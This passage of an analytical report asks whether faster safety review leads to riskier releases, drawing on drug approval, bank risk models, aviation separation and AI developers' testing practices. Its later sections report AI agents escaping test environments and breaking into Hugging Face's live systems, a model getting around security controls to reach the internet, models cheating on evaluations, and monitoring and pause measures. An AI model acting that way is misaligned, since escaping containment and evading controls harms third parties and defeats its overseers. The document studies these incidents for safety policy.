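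*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the drugs approved in this rush were less safe, by comparing drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. It first reported severe safety problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 near-deadline drugs, 15% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many.

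These percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had severe problems, so the effect is about nine more drugs with severe problems in thirteen years. With numbers this small, a few disputed warnings make a noticeable difference.

The 2012 study used a longer sample and controlled for each drug's priority status, novelty, target disease and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were still 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problems arise at the end of a review, when the FDA should be deciding how to describe a drug's risks on the label and how to manage them. A reviewer short of time might approve a useful drug with too weak a warning.

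FDA staff disputed this result too. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) says that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. With corrected data and additional variables, it found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors...* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a separate study of 219 drugs, also found no link between the timing of the review and later safety problems. It concluded that reviewers may have been unable to foresee these problems from the data they had. But only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new warnings, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

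The main difficulty is that reviewers don't choose at random which drugs to approve just before the deadline. They may finish the easy applications early and spend all the available time on the hard ones, and those drugs would probably have more safety problems under any timetable. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had been under review for a similar time before the Act, and the link remained.

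Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no law had set a deadline. In data from the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, with a rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in the US and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths, even among drugs for the same disease.

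The December drugs were no more novel than other drugs in their chemistry or in how they worked, which counts against the idea that regulators save hard cases for the end of the year. Surges were larger in years when approvals had been running low, and drugs from the busiest Decembers had the most reported side effects. Haste is therefore a plausible cause of the additional side effects. Reports are an imperfect measure, though, because widely used drugs generate more of them and many cases go unreported.

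Together, the studies make it more likely than not that rushed approvals are somewhat less safe, but they are much weaker evidence about fast approvals in general. A well-staffed agency can finish a review early without rushing. If the harm is real, it comes from a fixed deadline and a penalty for missing it, which prevent the agency from taking longer over a difficult drug.

#### Was the faster access worth it?

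Approving a drug a year sooner can save people who would have died waiting for it. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access under the Act saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimates that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the Act and later removed from the market for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. The paper calls this figure an extreme upper bound because it counts all the harm from those drugs, and slower reviews would not have prevented all of it. By these estimates, the benefit was at least three times the harm.

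The estimate of harm is less reliable than its label suggests. It relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and most people who have a heart attack do not report it as a side effect of their painkiller. The arthritis drug Vioxx won approval in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. If the lower number is right, 44% of the cases were fatal, and each person who died lost ten years of life, then Vioxx alone took about 390,000 years of life, more than the highest estimate of what the Act saved.

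That does not show that the Act did more harm than good. A slower review might also have approved Vioxx, since much of the evidence against it came from a trial that reported after approval. But the benefits of speed were spread over many drugs, while much of the harm may have come from Vioxx alone because it was so widely used, so the Act's net effect depends heavily on whether a slower review would have caught the drug's risks. Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether the surges they studied did more harm than good. They estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year, but add that if regulators are normally too cautious, even a rushed approval could do more good than harm.

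The Act funded faster review but did not commit the FDA to missing fewer dangerous drugs, so there is no offset share to calculate. The same is true of AI-assisted review that gets faster at the same miss rate.

### Banks' own risk models

Banking regulators gained a more detailed measure of risk. A bank must fund part of its lending with *capital*, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, ordinary company loans of a given size required the same capital however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that it would fail to repay within a year, and required less capital for loans that looked safer.

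Supervisors had to approve each model. A bank had to show that it had used the model in its own decisions for at least three years, and it then had to check the predictions against actual defaults every year. To encourage banks to do this, regulators set the formula so that capital requirements would be lower under the new approach than under the old one. Banks therefore received part of the reward for better measurement before anyone knew how well the new method would work.

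Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the result using German central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not.

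| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depends on bank's estimate | Capital does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The *risk weight* is the share of a loan that counts when regulators calculate the required capital. With a requirement of 8%, a €100 million loan needs about €3.9 million of capital at the first average weight and about €4.9 million at the second. So the loans backed by less capital defaulted more often. The models underestimated defaults in every year, during both the recession and the recovery.

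The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan already under the new system and the other still waiting. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default, and the bank whose capital depended on the estimate gave a lower one. Because the borrower was the same, riskier lending cannot explain the difference, so the estimates themselves must have been biased.

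The banks also seem to have known that they were understating risk, since they charged more interest on the loans that they reported as safer. This evidence is limited, because a bank might also charge more where it has little competition for a particular kind of customer, and because the researchers had to reconstruct the interest rates from repayments and company accounts. A second piece of evidence avoids both problems. The underestimates were largest for borrowers with low estimated risk. The capital formula is steepest for these borrowers, so lowering their estimates slightly saves a bank much more capital than lowering a high estimate by the same amount. The underestimates were also larger under the "advanced" version of the rules, which let banks estimate the size of losses as well as the chance of default.

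Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% compared with those that did not. They lent more to companies with low estimated risk, as the reform intended, but a low estimate no longer reliably indicated low risk. The extra lending resembles risk compensation, in which a driver with better brakes decides to drive faster because the car feels safer. But a bank did not need to feel safer to lend more, because the lower risk estimate freed capital for another loan.

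Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform raised the credit risk of banks, the opposite of its aim. That would be an offset share above 100%, but nobody had forecast a specific safety gain to compare it with, and biased measurement probably accounts for part of the loss. The evidence also covers only one country and one kind of lending, in a period that began with a financial crisis. It is still strong evidence of biased estimates. Behn and colleagues published a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, they argue for simpler and more transparent rules. Regulators kept the models but agreed in 2017 to limit how far the models could lower a bank's total requirement.

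### Closer flight levels

Aviation offers the best evidence that a regulator can use a safety gain to increase capacity and still keep risk within bounds. Until the late 1990s, aircraft above 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the distance required lower down. Most altimeters calculate height from air pressure, which changes less per foot in thinner air, so the same pressure error produces a larger height error.

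By the 1980s altimeters and autopilots had improved enough for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to study a return to 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The change began over the North Atlantic in 1997, then reached Europe in 2002 and US domestic airspace in 2005. It raised the number of cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from seven to thirteen. More aircraft could then fly at the height where they burn least fuel, and controllers had more room to separate traffic.

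ICAO chose the acceptable risk before the change. Its *target level of safety* allows at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours from loss of vertical separation for any reason. Errors in the equipment that measures and holds height may account for at most half of that. A collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents, so in a region with 10 million flight-hours a year, the overall target would allow about one collision every 40 years.

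To test a target like that, regulators measured height errors, which occur on every flight, and used a mathematical model to estimate the collision risk from them. The model combines how often aircraft pass each other on neighbouring levels, how likely they are to be directly in line when they do, and how likely their height errors are to add up to 1,000 feet. Regulators could not rely on waiting for collisions, because a region could go 20 years without one and still be several times over the limit.

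#### How regulators checked compliance

To use the closer levels, an aircraft needs two independent systems for measuring altitude, an autopilot that holds altitude and an alarm for deviations from it. For each type of aircraft, the average altimeter error may not exceed 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations may not exceed 245 feet, so almost every aircraft of an approved type should have an error of less than a quarter of the permitted spacing.

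Regulators then check the aircraft in service, because neither the pilot nor the controller can see an altimeter error. The controller's screen shows the height the aircraft transmits, which comes from the same faulty pressure reading. Ground stations avoid the problem by timing an aircraft's radio signals at several receivers and calculating its true height from the differences. Technicians can also carry a portable satellite-positioning unit on board. Analysts compare the measured height with weather data that give the true height of the assigned pressure level that day.

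Regional monitoring agencies collect these measurements and estimate the collision risk. When they find an aircraft outside the limit, they notify the operator and its national authority, which can withdraw permission to use the closer levels. Controllers also report aircraft that stray 300 feet or more from their assigned height. Europe began gathering measurements before 2002, and Eurocontrol, its air traffic organisation, had to use them to make a safety case before the new spacing took effect.

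#### Has it stayed safe?

The new spacing depended most directly on the risk from equipment errors, which monitoring agencies in Europe and North America have generally estimated to be below its target. But estimates of the overall risk have exceeded the overall target in parts of Africa and Asia, and in some years over the North Atlantic. Most of the excess comes from people putting an aircraft at the wrong level, for example when one control centre hands it over to another without passing on a change of height.

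Aircraft have collided in airspace with the closer spacing. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, but both were flying at the same level, so wider spacing between levels would probably not have prevented the collision. A 2015 collision over Senegal is more troubling, because under the old spacing an altitude error of 1,000 feet would not by itself have caused it. Controllers had assigned an air ambulance to 34,000 feet, but it was flying at 35,000 when it struck an oncoming airliner. Investigators found that the air ambulance had a history of altimeter faults that nobody had fixed. The airliner landed safely, but all seven people on the air ambulance died.

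Bringing the same aircraft closer together must increase the risk of collision at least slightly. ICAO required only that the risk stay below a stated level, and most of the evidence on equipment indicates that it did. The offset share could still be large if one counted all the safety that better altimeters would have provided with 2,000 feet of separation.

Monitoring also helped regulators deal with an unexpected side effect of satellite navigation, which keeps aircraft so close to the centre of their routes that two aircraft on the same route are now more likely to be exactly in line. If one is at the wrong height, a collision is more likely than it was when navigation was less accurate. Over the oceans, pilots can now fly a mile or two to the right of the route so that aircraft are more spread out. A regulator that looked only at the accuracy of navigation would have missed the added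 collision risk. This was not risk compensation, since nobody took more risk because they felt safer.

### Regulators that now use AI

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it had completed a trial of AI in scientific reviews, and one of its officials said the tool had cut some tasks from three days to minutes. In June it gave all staff access to Elsa, an AI assistant that can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help choose which factories to inspect.

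Saving a lot of time on one task may shorten a review only slightly. If a reviewer saves three days on an application that takes 300, the decision comes 1% sooner, unless the AI also speeds up the slow parts, such as waiting for a company to answer questions. Reviewers may also have to check the AI's output. In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency said staff did not have to use it.

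Elsa did not change the ordinary deadlines, because the FDA and the industry had already negotiated deadlines that run until September 2027. Reviewers of ordinary drugs could therefore, in principle, spend the saved time on closer scrutiny. Also in June 2025, the FDA separately announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, aiming to cut their reviews from 10 or 12 months to one or two. The plan relied mainly on companies submitting material early and on experts from across the agency meeting to decide together, so neither the time saved nor any mistakes can be attributed to AI alone.

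Nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted reviews miss more or fewer dangerous drugs than reviews without AI. Vioxx was on the market for more than five years before its withdrawal. A similar mistake in a review from late 2025 might not be discovered until after 2030, and the FDA will have changed its AI tools many times by then.

In US nuclear licensing, by contrast, shorter deadlines came before evidence of how much time AI could save. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running. The order also told the NRC to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can collect from applicants. As with the drug deadlines, a late review can cost the agency money.

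Two months later, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports in licence applications, with people checking the drafts. A tool like this saves the applicant's time more than the regulator's. It could add to the regulator's work if applications became easier to write and companies submitted more of them, or if the drafts contained convincing errors.

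The NRC has become faster. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled. But the commission was also under new political pressure and was changing its procedures, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. The effect on safety is not yet known, because the reactor will not operate for years. Serious reactor accidents are also so rare that even a large rise in their probability might not show up for decades.

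### Why aviation did better

Both banks and airlines had countable failures. It is usually clear whether a company has repaid its loan or defaulted, and supervisors required banks to compare their estimates with the results every year. The estimates were still too low in all five years that Behn and colleagues studied. Counting failures is therefore not enough if nobody uses the counts to correct the estimates.

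A bigger difference was that each bank produced the estimate with its own model, and needed less capital if the estimate was low. An airline also benefits if its altimeters look accurate, but it cannot influence what a ground station records as the aircraft flies overhead. Supervisors approved the banks' models, but checking a model with thousands of parameters, using data the bank had supplied, is much harder than checking a height. They could have checked the models against the interest rates that banks charged, much as ground stations check altimeters, but the rules based the capital requirement on the models alone.

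Drug regulators get the slowest feedback. A ground station may record a drifting altimeter on the aircraft's next flight nearby, but it may take years and a large trial to show that a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway. Even then, researchers can't easily say whether a longer review would have caught the problem, which is why they still disagree about the review deadlines from the 1990s. The FDA also had a financial reason to meet those deadlines and faced no comparable penalty for approving a drug that later proved dangerous.

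Aviation also had an easier problem. Altimeter error has physical causes, and an altimeter does not become more accurate when a ground station monitors it. Pachocki expects AI models to become better at detecting tests, so a low failure rate in tests may not mean a low failure rate in use. Some AI failures still happen often enough to be counted, such as a coding agent deleting files it was told to leave alone. Outsiders could check a developer's figures for these failures, much as ground stations check altimeters. Loss of control over a much more capable system is closer to the nuclear case, except that engineers know far more about how a reactor fails than about how such an AI system would.

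## Have AI developers turned faster testing into faster releases?

AI developers have automated much of their safety testing, and the leading ones have released models more often since 2024, but nobody has shown that faster testing caused the faster releases. In 2025 OpenAI said that better training methods had sped up its releases and that testing had to keep up. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back training until they had better safeguards, although AI was by then speeding up much of their research.

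### OpenAI's testing times

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a far more capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the tests, said the tests had also become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

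They also complained that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by giving models extra training in dangerous subjects such as biology, but had done this only with older, weaker models. Their other complaint was that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of a model and then released a later one. OpenAI said the two versions were nearly identical.

OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence could hold for tests that a computer can run and mark, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had not given its newer models the extra training. Automation also does little for outside experts, who need time to learn how to get the best out of a model. METR said it had tested o3 before release "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools, and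 that more effort would probably have got better performance from the model (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

The people who complained blamed competition. "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," one tester said of o3 (quoted by Outsource Accelerator). A year earlier, OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. A member of the team responsible admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it" (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). Because the launch date determined how long the tests took, faster tests would have let OpenAI do more of them that week but probably wouldn't have brought the launch forward.

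### Automated tests for a "faster cadence"

Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its rules for dangerous capabilities. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a growing set of automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence" of model improvements. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself attributes the faster cadence to OpenAI having learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which could produce new capabilities with less training than before. By this account, releases sped up first and automated testing followed.

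Under the framework, every new frontier model goes through the automated tests before release. Each test has a preset threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A group of senior OpenAI staff reads the results. If no score reaches its threshold, the group can recommend taking no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI promises periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

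OpenAI can therefore release a model based on automated tests alone. The framework has no rule that lets OpenAI release models faster when its tests improve. But if every release had needed weeks of expert work instead of automated tests, OpenAI would have had to hire many more experts, release less often or test less.

The framework also treats speed as a danger. If AI let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted several months, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason is that new risks could appear faster than its oversight could find them.

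Anthropic gave the clearest account of using AI to speed up testing in its *system card* (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It reported that staff, under time pressure, used the model itself to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own tests, but didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Using the model saved time on safety testing. Without it, Anthropic might have released Opus 4.6 later, or kept the same date and run fewer tests.

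Model cards can also come out after the models they describe. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

### How often do developers release models?

Anthropic and OpenAI both released their main models more often in late 2025 and early 2026 than they had in 2024.

| Developer | Period | Average gap between main releases |
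|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 (March 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 119 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 69 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 113 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 70 days |

These averages depend on what counts as a main release. Adding GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised in programming, would shorten OpenAI's average gaps to about 90 and 53 days. Google's gaps were less regular. It released Gemini 2.0 ten months after Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro about three and a half months later, and Gemini 3 eight months after that, in November 2025.

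More releases don't necessarily mean more risk. If a company releases twice as many models and each is half as big an improvement, capabilities grow no faster than before, and the public may learn about new problems sooner. But each release is also another chance for testing to miss a problem.

Ordinary software development offers a rough parallel. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams every year about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes go wrong. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used AI more delivered more software, but their deliveries were still less stable.

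DORA's researchers suspected in 2024 that AI made it easy to write a lot of code at once, and big changes are more likely to break something. If so, producing more code would lead to more failures whether or not anybody felt safer. The surveys also rely on people's reports about their own teams and can't establish that AI caused the difference. A software team usually notices a failed change within hours and can undo it, but an AI developer may not discover a dangerous flaw in a model until long after release.

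### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best measurement of a developer's speed, but it covers capabilities rather than releases. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

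METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

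METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

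METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason for secrecy if one wants AI to develop more slowly, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the main conclusion.

There are reasons to want a check on what developers say about their own speed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning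 threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, 2026). Its May review of an earlier risk report had found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026).

METR's estimate doesn't show that better oversight led to faster development. If its figures are right, AI sped up the research directly, and Anthropic could have released models faster without changing its tests. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been more relevant here. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety work at Anthropic has kept pace with the work it is supposed to oversee.

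### The delays of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI did so first, after one of its evaluations endangered another company, Hugging Face, in July. According to OpenAI's report, as described in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), the agents being tested combined several software weaknesses to escape their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

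OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes how engineers meanwhile isolated risky work from the internet, attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring. Monitoring now begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

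The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company accepted higher costs and delays in return for more safety, so it was not converting every safety gain into speed.

The slowdown was mostly limited to one class of models, however. On 7 August, preliminary evidence indicated that a forthcoming model called Astra might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, so OpenAI restricted it to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and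 that the total fell by only about 2%.

The 85% measures computing power, not risk, so it is not an offset share. Moving work from Astra to weaker models probably reduced the danger. But restricting the most capable model barely reduced overall training, and some of the experiments on weaker models may have helped OpenAI build stronger ones later. OpenAI remarks that chips subject to new controls will naturally be put to other uses. Its announcement page for Astra was online on 3 September (Fortune (2026)), less than four weeks after the restrictions began.

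In late September OpenAI paused training again. Its agents had escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend, and the improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The company had also just disclosed that agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Altman and Brockman's 30 November essay again gave safety as the reason for this delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the trigger as an internal model that got around security controls to reach the internet.

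The sequence from July to September is the closest recorded example of the permission argument in practice. OpenAI stopped some training, improved its safeguards with the help of AI monitors, and resumed because it judged the safeguards good enough, which they were not. This is not a clear case of risk compensation, because OpenAI was returning to its earlier course rather than exceeding it. But it shows how a developer can overrate a safety improvement even when it has just had a serious incident and is trying hard to be careful.

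Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident had prompted this delay. Amodei called the downside "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

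Six weeks is a long time in that race, but the delay offset only a small part of the recent acceleration. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, stopping all progress for six weeks would still have left its average over a year at about 1.7 times the old rate, and other research could continue while pretraining waited. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up speed for safety. It is also evidence that concern about risk limits Anthropic's speed, which is a precondition for risk compensation.

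### Competition, computing power and better methods

Developers had several other reasons to release models faster, and most of them would have applied even if safety testing had stayed slow.

Competition explains the shortened tests well. According to the complaints about both GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI was trying to meet a launch date or get ahead of its rivals. Companies can also speed each other up without meaning to. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to improve the industry's safety practices when it is in the lead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, who thinks those practices are still badly inadequate, doesn't think the improvements justify the acceleration.

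Better training methods explain much of the faster progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up on three out of four measures of capability. The acceleration seemed to come from models trained to reason at length, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This fits OpenAI's account of why it needed faster tests.

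Computing power is a weaker explanation at Anthropic, where METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the recent acceleration. It may matter more at OpenAI, which says its researchers are each running more experiments partly because they have far more chips than in 2025.

AI also helps with the research itself. By mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 standard workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this would more than double a researcher's output if the code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI warns that research progress will increase less than these measures of activity, because the tasks that AI can't do will take up more of people's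 time.

Measuring the effect of faster testing on release dates would require knowing when each model would have come out if testing had stayed slow. That depends on whether testing was holding up the release. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build a model and then 30 days to test it. Cutting the tests to three days shortens the cycle from 120 days to 93, which lets the company release about 29% more models a year. But if engineers also need those 30 days to prepare the product, faster tests don't bring the release forward.

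Outsiders don't have the records needed to tell whether faster testing has led to faster releases. A company could list the tasks it had to finish before each release and note which one finished last. It could also compare launches where tests overran with those where tests went smoothly. If the launches stayed on schedule in both cases, testing did not determine the release date.

OpenAI kept to its launch date for GPT-4o and compressed the safety tests to meet it. That suggests safety testing was not delaying OpenAI much in 2024, so faster testing could not have sped up releases much. By the second half of 2026, however, missing safeguards were delaying training at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Faster or better oversight could now bring the next model out sooner, even if it rarely did so before.

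Even a proven link between faster tests and faster releases would not be enough to calculate an offset share, because no developer has published miss rates from before and after it automated its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned and then restored limited access. This is a useful record of one model, but it doesn't show how many flaws the tests missed in others.

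### Could developers simply be getting used to the risk?

People can also take more risk because nothing has gone wrong yet, even when safety hasn't improved. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

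Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four causes: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, warnings that get lost between departments, and weakening independent oversight. They find the same causes in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. As for oversight, AI companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

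This account plausibly explains how testing could shrink from six months to a few days without anyone deciding to be reckless, but there is little evidence that this has happened. All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their AI evidence would also fit companies that are learning and adapting, writing that "consistency is not proof". They also concede that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were.

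One proposed way to test whether companies are normalising risk or learning is to compare successive versions of each company's safety policy. The rules should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if companies are normalising risk, and change when new safety information arrives if they are learning.

OpenAI's record so far gives some support to both explanations, competition and learning. Its 2025 framework responds to competition by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival. But the same framework also added AI self-improvement as a separate danger to track, and the stricter controls of 2026 followed security failures. Both changes are what one would expect of a company that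 was learning.

The same records could help distinguish normalization from risk compensation. A company that compensates should loosen its rules soon after its safeguards improve, whereas one that is getting used to danger could loosen them after any long period without incidents.

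## What does faster review leave unchanged?

Even with faster review, people need as much time to weigh evidence, consult those affected and hear appeals, and harm takes as long to appear after a release. Faster review also doesn't show how many dangerous flaws the reviewers missed. AI has mainly sped up the testing and analysis of models, so if releases speed up as well, the slower parts of oversight have to handle more models in the same time.

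### Which stages does AI shorten?

Oversight of a frontier model can involve up to seven stages.

| Stage | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Running and marking automatic tests | Laboratory work, and comparisons with human performance |
| Analysis | Most of the work, where answers are easy to check | Checking what the AI produced |
| Judgment | Preparing the case | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
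| Consultation | Summarising replies | Outsiders reading the proposal and agreeing on a reply |
| Appeal | Searching the record | Preparing and hearing both sides |
| Enforcement | Spotting violations | Legal disputes, and withdrawing a model already in use |
| Learning from harm | Noticing early signs | The harm itself developing |

AI helps most with analysis. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary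 would do.

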